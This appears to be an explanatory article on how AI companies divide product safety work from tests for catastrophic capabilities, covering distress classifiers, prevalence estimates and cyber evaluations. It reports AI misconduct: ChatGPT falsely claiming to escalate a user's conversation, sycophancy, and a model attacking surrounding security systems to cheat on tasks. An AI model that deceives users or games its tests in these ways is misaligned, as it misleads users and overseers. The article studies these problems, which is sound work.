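# How AI companies divide safety work between harms in current products and tests for extremely dangerous capabilities

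## The two kinds of safety work and where they came from

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to keep those models from doing harm. Much of this work is of two kinds. Product safety work means finding, measuring and reducing harm from AI products that people already use, such as a chatbot that coaches someone with an eating disorder or writes letters for a scammer. Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing whether a model can do something that could contribute to mass death or comparable damage, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A company can do both kinds of work on the same model in the same week. At OpenAI, they became separate jobs about three years apart, and the people who do them are trying to answer different questions.

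The threshold for calling a harm extreme is partly a matter of convention. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they also included political disasters such as a war between states. Anthropic, in a policy of the same year, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, Anthropic also required that the model directly cause the damage and that the damage would not have happened without it. Product safety work has no such minimum, so an injury to one user is enough. Small harms that add up over hundreds of millions of users are harder to classify. Shevlane and colleagues wanted harm that is extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment", which seems to exclude most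 of these cases.

### One model from training to daily use

Before a company trains a new chatbot model, its product safety staff can ask who might get hurt and what in the training would make that more likely. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, and the company then trains it further by rewarding the kinds of answer it wants. Staff can remove some kinds of text from the training data with a classifier, a program that sorts messages or documents into categories such as "possible self-harm" or "harmless". In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI staff admitted that they had first seen GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, as an internal research object, and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than they might have.

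Staff who test for dangerous capabilities check whether the same partly trained model could enable a catastrophe. A model may become skilled at deception or weapons design even though nobody set out to teach it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed testing weaker models first, for early warning, and then testing the larger model at regular intervals during its training. If the results were bad enough, the company would delay or pause the training run.

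After training ends, only staff and invited outsiders can use the model for a while. Both groups now do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or product behave harmfully. On the product side, testers write as customers might, posing as a frightened teenager, a man planning a scam, or someone who wants to hide an eating disorder from her parents. They need to test roughly what customers will get, with the safeguards on. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, a filter, monitoring or an account ban. Testers also look for over-refusal, which is the rejection of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses.

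People who test for dangerous capabilities often want those safeguards removed. They are trying to measure the best performance the model is capable of, and drawing out that performance is called elicitation. Steven Adler, who ran such tests at OpenAI, says in the Cognitive Revolution interview *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, failed tasks by misplacing brackets when writing JSON, a standard data format. A careless tester would have concluded that the model lacked the ability being tested, but an outsider might have fixed the brackets with a little extra software and found the ability was there.

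A model that performs well may still offer no more help than a library or a search engine. So testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have. One way is to give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how they do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) faults ordinary red-teaming because exercises tend to stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, and the reports rarely include a comparison with what a determined person could have managed by web search.

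The company then has to decide about release. Product safety staff want to know whether the safeguards are ready, and they may prefer to start with a limited group of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. For dangerous capabilities, the company follows a frontier safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when one appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. What the company connects the model to also matters. A model with internet access can do more, including more harm, than the same model without it, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) concludes that it will need different and probably stricter tests. When the company releases the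 model, it also publishes a system card, a report describing the model's tests and safeguards.

Product safety staff ask who is being hurt and how often, and after release they can begin to answer by counting. They measure prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which a given problem occurs. Even a small share can mean many people. If one user in a thousand shows signs of a crisis, a product with 100 million users has 100,000 people showing those signs. Some problems are also easy to miss until people have used the product for a while. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, may please everyone in a short trial but harm users over weeks.

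Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons to continue testing for dangerous capabilities as well. Users find applications and prompting tricks that no tester thought of, and the company may keep updating the model.

### Where alignment research fits

Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals and follow the rules their developers intend, overlaps with both kinds of safety work but doesn't fit wholly within either. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions against its developer's rules is badly aligned, and it is also an example of harm from a current product. A model that deceives the people supervising it is badly aligned too, and could cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do it. An alignment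 evaluation might check whether a model resists being shut down or pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it. They wanted both because a developer who finds a dangerous ability needs strong assurance about how the model will behave before releasing it.

The overlap can be commercially useful. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow a user's intentions, began as research on long-term alignment problems. Developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3, partly because they stayed on task and were less likely to produce something harmful or false. But an alignment researcher can also spend a year studying how to supervise systems smarter than people without measuring harm to users or testing a model for weapons skills.

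### GPT-3 and other people's products

The two kinds of safety work separated only recently. In June 2020 OpenAI, then a much smaller company, began letting outside developers build on GPT-3 through an API, which let their programs send text to the model and get text back. Its first product safety problem was therefore the safety of other companies' products. OpenAI's main control was to review applications before they could go live, asking who would use them, how open-ended they were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It also promised to end access for uses that caused "physical, emotional, or psychological harm to people".

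Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage this work. He says the company then had about 180 employees, including about 30 on the applied team. OpenAI prohibited certain uses but had no content policy, and its filter for catching bad output was, he says, "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to adjust the filter's confidence threshold for flagging output. The change took little engineering time, and it made the company's rules easier to enforce and the product less annoying for customers. He later worked on a replacement filter and then on the moderation API, OpenAI's tool for detecting content that breaks its rules. The need for this work was growing quickly. By March 2021, VentureBeat reported, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and together they generated 4.5 billion words a day with it.

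OpenAI's staff had not prepared for much of what went wrong. They had worried most about political disinformation and, with a later coding model, malware. Because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output, but a pilot study showed that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules. Meanwhile, the company caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Academic tests were little help because they often did not reflect the misuse that staff saw in practice, so OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

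### The Replika dispute

Replika was a harder case because nobody was obviously misusing it. The app let people create AI friends using OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Its use grew rapidly during the pandemic. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexual conversations were common. When the company began charging for erotic messages, distraught customers wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

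This alarmed Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI. Nobody had trained the model to give therapy, and people were relying on it when they were most vulnerable. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on the company's internal chat, Krueger and some colleagues argued that it was risky to let Replika use the technology at all, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

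Adler connects that ban with a different customer, a text-based role-playing game. In *Moral hazard*, an October 2025 essay in DT Next, he recalls that the game's stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction, and that the model sometimes started it. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. Months of debate followed. However, the reason he gives for the ban applies equally to Replika. The staff worried less about the erotica than about the strength of users' emotional attachment, which they had no tools to manage safely.

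Krueger now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and Adler spoke years later, when OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' deaths, and hindsight may have influenced their memories. The older documents support them in part. The 2020 rules on access mention emotional and psychological harm, but the 2022 account of lessons learned, which both of them helped to write, does not list emotional dependence among its examples of misuse. Perhaps that is because a classifier judges pieces of text, and dependence is hard to see in any one message.

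### Dangerous capabilities become a separate job

Adler next led the work on GPT-4's deployment, from shortly before training finished until the first approvals for early, limited use. He remembers a "pretty big schism" among the staff. Some were mainly concerned with whether people could use GPT-4 itself to do harm. Others feared that its release would set off a race between companies, and thought another month of testing this particular model would resolve very little.

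By then he wanted to work on longer-term questions himself. He joined the governance team under Jade Leung and, with Rosie Campbell, led its dangerous-capability evaluations. Some of the tests were about deception and persuasion. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, which he wrote under his online name (sjadler, 2025), mentions tests of whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code and whether it could persuade them to vote a certain way. Most language-model tests at the time were multiple-choice quizzes, but the team built longer, interactive tasks. It kept each task separate from the tools and prompts that a model used to solve it, so that a later tester could try a better set-up on the same task.

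The ideas were spreading between companies in the same months. In May 2023, Leung and co-authors including people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper noted that existing tests measured qualities such as bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and that very few were aimed at harm on an extreme scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Adler counts among his team's achievements, followed in July. Anthropic also published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first frontier safety frameworks, in 2023. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied decisions about a model to the results of tests for extreme risks.

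OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the framework. The company had announced the team in October 2023, under Aleksander Madry, to track catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the team had four members in December, including Madry, and that he hoped to reach 15 to 20, about the size of each of the company's two other safety teams. One of those teams dealt with the risks of current products, and the other, Superalignment, worked on future systems more capable than people. Preparedness covered the period in between. Adler helped with the framework but stayed on the governance team, and he later researched how people could prove online that they are human. He left at the end of 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported.

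Madry drew the boundaries differently when he spoke to other researchers that December. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said that Safety Systems, the team for current products, worried about "bad people exploiting our systems", Superalignment about bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness about bad people doing bad things with AI. This was a quick sketch, and the first and last of those jobs are hard to tell apart unless one adds that Preparedness dealt with catastrophes. It also has no obvious place for the Replika user who had grown dependent on a chatbot, since that case involved no bad person and, in the sense he meant, no bad AI. The same month, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he told a Senate forum that work on catastrophic risk was "just one piece" of the company's approach to safety. The present-day problems he listed beside it were bias,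 hallucination (a model's false statements) and misuse.

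## How harms in a product already in use are found and reduced

Madry's list did not include emotional dependence or mental distress, and OpenAI was slow to look for them in ChatGPT. In March 2025, executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

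By October OpenAI had a routine for such problems. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists five steps: define the problem, measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and measure again. Anthropic works similarly. When the problem is users' distress, most of the difficulty is in measuring it, because the relevant conversations are rare and resemble many harmless ones.

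### Deciding what counts as harm

A company starts with a usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions rules against scams, dangerous challenges for minors, and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Such rules work well enough against scammers, whom the company can ban, but they are little use when someone tells ChatGPT that he wants to die. He hasn't broken a rule, and banning him might make things worse, so the company instead needs a rule for how the model should respond.

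OpenAI writes rules for the model at two levels. Under the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with distress and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. More detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. For example, the guide on emotional reliance has to distinguish someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT from someone whose attachment to it is crowding out friends, obligations or their own well-being.

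Anthropic's policy staff consider five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to a person's autonomy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the staff also bring in outside specialists, in areas such as terrorism, child safety and mental health, to test the policy by giving the model difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, staff and outside specialists examined when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed people with voting questions to a reliable source.

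Experts don't always agree on what a good reply is. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people answering at random would agree half the time, so the clinicians shared a standard, but a fairly imprecise one. Any score for how well a model handles distress is at least as imprecise as that standard.

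### Finding the conversations

Companies can use methods older than chatbots against child sexual abuse images and fraud. Anthropic computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A match with a known image needs very little interpretation, since the image is illegal whoever uploads it. A new image has no match, so a classifier or a person has to judge it.

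Fraud often leaves traces in account behaviour. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in activity, follow hacker forums and social media, and compare what they find with outside reports. They can also have a model summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together, which can expose an operation whose individual messages look harmless.

The only sign that a user is in distress may be what they write, and its meaning depends on context. A request for help with a goodbye letter, for example, is ordinary if the writer is changing jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both run classifiers over conversations. Anthropic's self-harm classifier scans Claude.ai chats as they happen and is deliberately broad, flagging fiction about suicide as well as apparent suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that some replies had got past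 the company's blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

A classifier finds only the kinds of problem it was built to find. To discover others, companies study large samples of conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio (Claude insights and observations) groups conversations into broad topics so that staff can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. OpenAI has used AI models as judges to look for bad behaviour across millions of conversations. OpenAI says these judges found problems that users had complained about, others that showed only in a slight change of tone, and some that users apparently hadn't noticed. The last kind is the hardest to verify, because there is no complaint to compare with the judge's result.

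Users can report problems too, but they may not know how. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. The tools might have caught the problem without a report from Brooks if someone had run them on his conversations and acted on the results.

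Anthropic has a separate procedure for warnings from users or third parties. It says staff assess how specific and imminent a suicide risk appears to be, then decide what to do.

### Estimating how many people are affected

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are the best-known attempt to count users in distress. The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

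Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On that basis, 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* made the same calculation but described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. That figure covers anyone whose messages contained possible signs, whether or not they wanted help, and no clinician had diagnosed them.

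It also isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been unwell anyway, and many presumably got a sensible reply. To estimate harm, one would also need to know how often the replies were bad. OpenAI said that an update had made unsatisfactory replies 65 to 80 percent less common in these conversations, but it did not say how common they had been before. Its claim would fit a fall from 50 percent to 15 percent or from 1 percent to 0.3 percent.

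OpenAI also didn't explain how it sampled the conversations, how many it examined or how it got from flagged messages to affected users. It called the analysis initial and warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improved. The figures are now more than a year old. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by September 2026. If 0.07 percent still held, that would be at least 630,000 people a week, but the model and its users have both changed since the analysis.

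### Why most flags can be wrong

Because these conversations are rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90 percent of the 560,000 people who show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 504,000 people, but it would also wrongly flag about 8 million of the more than 799 million others. About 6 percent of its flags would be right.

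| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 8,498,400 | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 504,000 | 799,440 | 1,303,440 | 38.7% |

Cutting the false flags by 90% helps a great deal, but most flags would still be wrong. In both cases the classifier would also miss 56,000 people. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier catches. A company can usually get more of one by accepting less of the other. OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease.

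The same errors can ruin an estimate of prevalence. With the 1 percent error rate, the classifier flags 1.06 percent of all users, 15 times the true share. An analyst can subtract the false flags she expects, but she has to know the error rate almost exactly. If she believes it is 0.95 percent when it is really 1 percent, she will estimate that about 0.13 percent of users are affected, nearly double the real 0.07 percent. This example supports OpenAI's warning that small differences in measurement could greatly change its numbers.

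If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag and read for 30 hours a week, a company would need about 24,000 reviewers to get through 8.5 million flags a week, and about 3,600 to get through 1.3 million. To send fewer flags to people, the company could have a slower AI model read the whole conversation first. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, among its detection tools. If this second check kept 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones, it would reduce the 8.5 million flags to about 534,000, and 85 percent of those would be correct.

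That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily wrongly flag a novelist writing in the voice of a suicidal narrator. The two checks together would also miss about 106,000 of the 560,000 people.

### What human reviewers do

OpenAI's reviewers see a flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the person's earlier behaviour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case for a more detailed investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. People can appeal against a ban.

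OpenAI has handled suicide risk differently from threats to others. In August 2025 it had a small team reviewing such threats, but it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. It later introduced alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. When the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, they may notify the parents by email, text message or phone notification, without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 the company was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a similar message.

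An alert that arrives late may be worthless. OpenAI has very few people searching millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing material, and they are falling behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found that alerts to parents had not gone out when they should have. Whatever the cause in those cases, a small team would probably struggle with so many messages unless automated checks first removed nearly all the false flags.

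OpenAI has many more people who read conversations to improve ChatGPT's replies, rather than to step in when a user is in danger. Cox reported that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate replies to real users. Leaked documents showed them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Their ratings may improve replies in a later version. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, although it admits that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

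### Choosing a safeguard

How sure a company needs to be depends on what it will do next. Anthropic's broad classifier makes sense because its usual result is a banner on Claude.ai offering a helpline or a chat with a trained professional. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake can ignore it. A mistaken ban or police visit could do real damage, so a company should want much better evidence, and a human decision, before either step.

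Other safeguards change the model's reply. Companies train models to respond with sympathy, withhold instructions for self-harm and suggest seeking help from a person. They can also add guidance through the system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. In 2025 OpenAI began routing messages that showed acute distress to models it thought would handle them better, even if the user had chosen another model. When it suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions in the middle of a conversation or, in a few cases, stop Claude from replying.

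Some simple fixes take months to reach users. After a study with an M.I.T. lab produced troubling findings about heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

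OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Signs of danger could also be spread over several conversations, none of which looked alarming alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are meant to address this problem. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes still reduce privacy somewhat, since a person who starts a new chat may reasonably expect ChatGPT not to draw on earlier ones.

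### Testing whether the fix worked

OpenAI measured the effects of its October 2025 update in three ways. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real traffic fell by 65 percent both in conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm, and by about 80 percent where users seemed emotionally reliant. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the new version of GPT-5 at 92 percent and the previous version at 27 percent. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o, an older model.

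The clinicians' results are probably the most trustworthy of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. The automated grader scores replies against the taxonomies that OpenAI also uses to train the model, so a high score partly shows that the model has learned what the grader rewards. The low starting score of 27 percent is also misleading. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models were handling badly, so the score is a very poor measure of how the old version treated ordinary users. The M.I.T. lab's finding that OpenAI's newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises gives some outside support for the improvement.

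A fix can make something else worse, so the addendum also covers other problems. Most scores for prohibited content improved, but the score for extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent. The rate of false answers on a factual quiz rose from 49 to 52 percent. These changes are small, and the update may not have caused them.

OpenAI tested the safety summaries in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Across several conversations, safe replies improved by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. Within single long conversations, a related update improved safe replies by 16 percent for harm to others and 50 percent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the gains don't show how often the model still fails. If the 39 percent is a relative gain, a model that had replied safely 50 percent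 of the time would now do so about 70 percent of the time, while one that started at 70 percent would reach about 97 percent.

The company also checked the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

Anthropic has published more of its starting rates. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in December 2025, describes the company's tests on suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5, its newest large model, responded appropriately to a single, clearly risky message 98.6 percent of the time, barely more than the older Opus 4.1 at 97.2 percent. Over several turns of conversation, Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent and Opus 4.1 only 56 percent.

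The most demanding test used real conversations that people had shared through Claude's feedback button. Staff had each model continue a conversation in which an older Claude had sometimes replied badly, as though the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. Testing only single messages would have made Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe.

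When Anthropic used the same method to test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10 percent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 37 percent. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasised disagreeing with users. Testers sometimes found this disagreement excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus. Over-refusal was less of a problem, as Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 percent of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research.

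### Watching for the next problem

A new model can handle some harms worse than an older one did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. That was quick, but another company's app built on the same model wouldn't automatically have the new instructions. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with GPT-3's customers. In September, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on the standard safety tests, which include user well-being. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

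Monitoring can also restart the process by revealing a problem less obvious than a crisis. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. One classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice about what to do in their own lives. Another found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

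Anthropic chose to work on relationship advice because far more people asked for it. Relationships made up 12 percent of the advice conversations but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude tended to agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Users also argued back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and the rate of sycophancy was 18 percent when they did, compared with 9 percent when they did not. Staff built artificial training scenarios from the ways users pushed back. For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

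In a later stress test, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other kinds of advice. Anthropic cautioned that many things change between models, so it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Comparing two models that differed only in that data would have answered the question better.

Outsiders may find problems that a company's own tests miss, partly because they imitate different users. Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-safety group, tested Claude with accounts representing people aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and stayed on the subject when they tried to change it. But the group advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudged when to give information,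 when to listen and when to refer someone to a person who could help. In October 2026, the group judged ChatGPT for Teens more harshly, finding failures in five key areas and calling the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Nearly all these tests, inside and outside the companies, judge what the model writes, not what happens to the person who reads it. They can therefore miss that a reply every clinician approved didn't help the user, or that a clumsy one got someone to call a friend. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and proposed interviewing people afterwards.

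## How a model is tested for extremely dangerous capabilities

Staff who test a model for extremely dangerous capabilities have to work out what a catastrophe would require, then check how much of that the model could supply. They can't learn about the danger by reading what users wrote, as product safety staff can, because the attack they worry about hasn't happened and the model usually isn't on sale yet.

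### From a feared attack to a threshold

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they would need and what currently stops them. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has two. In one, a person with a basic technical background wants to make a known weapon but lacks the skill. In the other, a well-resourced team wants to develop a new weapon but lacks the rare experts it needs.

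The company then turns each threat model into a capability threshold. Anthropic says a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help the person with basic training, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could in effect replace the rare experts. A model that explains textbook methods might therefore reach CB-1 but be of little use to a specialist.

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means strongly defended. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. Neither condition contains a number, so testers have to choose the tasks and decide how good a result has to be.

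### Testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main results. Staff first used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, but the flaws were public, so its training data might have included some of the answers.

To reduce that problem, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got the target to run its commands 39 percent of the time, down from 100 percent on the first set. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, but a drop this large is a good reason to distrust the first score. During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had given it.

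The baseline was GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian website's review of the model, lists these results:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

To draw out more of Astra's capabilities, OpenAI tested it with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for people who defend computer systems, instead of testing the version that ordinary customers get. Anthropic similarly runs some of its tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards.

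Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow, because an attacker who needs one working exploit can run a model many times and ignore the failures. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol's success rate was 55.9 percent with one attempt and 68.7 percent with four. If each attempt had been independent and had the same chance of success, four attempts would have brought it to about 96 percent. It fell short presumably because some tasks were beyond it every time. Repeated attempts therefore help testers tell bad luck from a real limit. Astra solved almost every task within four attempts, so SRE-Bench can't measure much further improvement.

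Specialists then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When someone opened a web file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also gained full control of the operating system, starting from an account with no special rights. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

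The specialists' results probably mattered more than the scores because they are much closer to the wording of the threshold. But one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from them. It erred on the side of caution, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

### Safeguards, review and the published report

Once a model crosses a threshold, staff have to show that the company can still release it safely. OpenAI considered how Astra could cause severe harm, either under a malicious user's direction or by taking unauthorised action itself.

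OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. When tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with classifiers, monitoring and stricter limits for accounts that look risky.

To test for unauthorised action, staff gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without active cyber safeguards, so the 56 percent figure does not describe Sol in normal use.

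According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The company then publishes the system card and may later revise parts of it. OpenAI (2026) updated several of Astra's alignment evaluations on 22 September, almost three weeks after release, and put the new results in an appendix.

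A system card can also omit information outsiders need to judge a test. Experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies helped develop STREAM, a checklist of what a company should report about its chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to look for ways to improve three companies' reports from spring 2025.

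### Uplift trials in biology

Hacking is relatively easy to test because testers can run an exploit to see whether it works. They can't responsibly test a biological weapon that way, so they use indirect evidence, including trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance.

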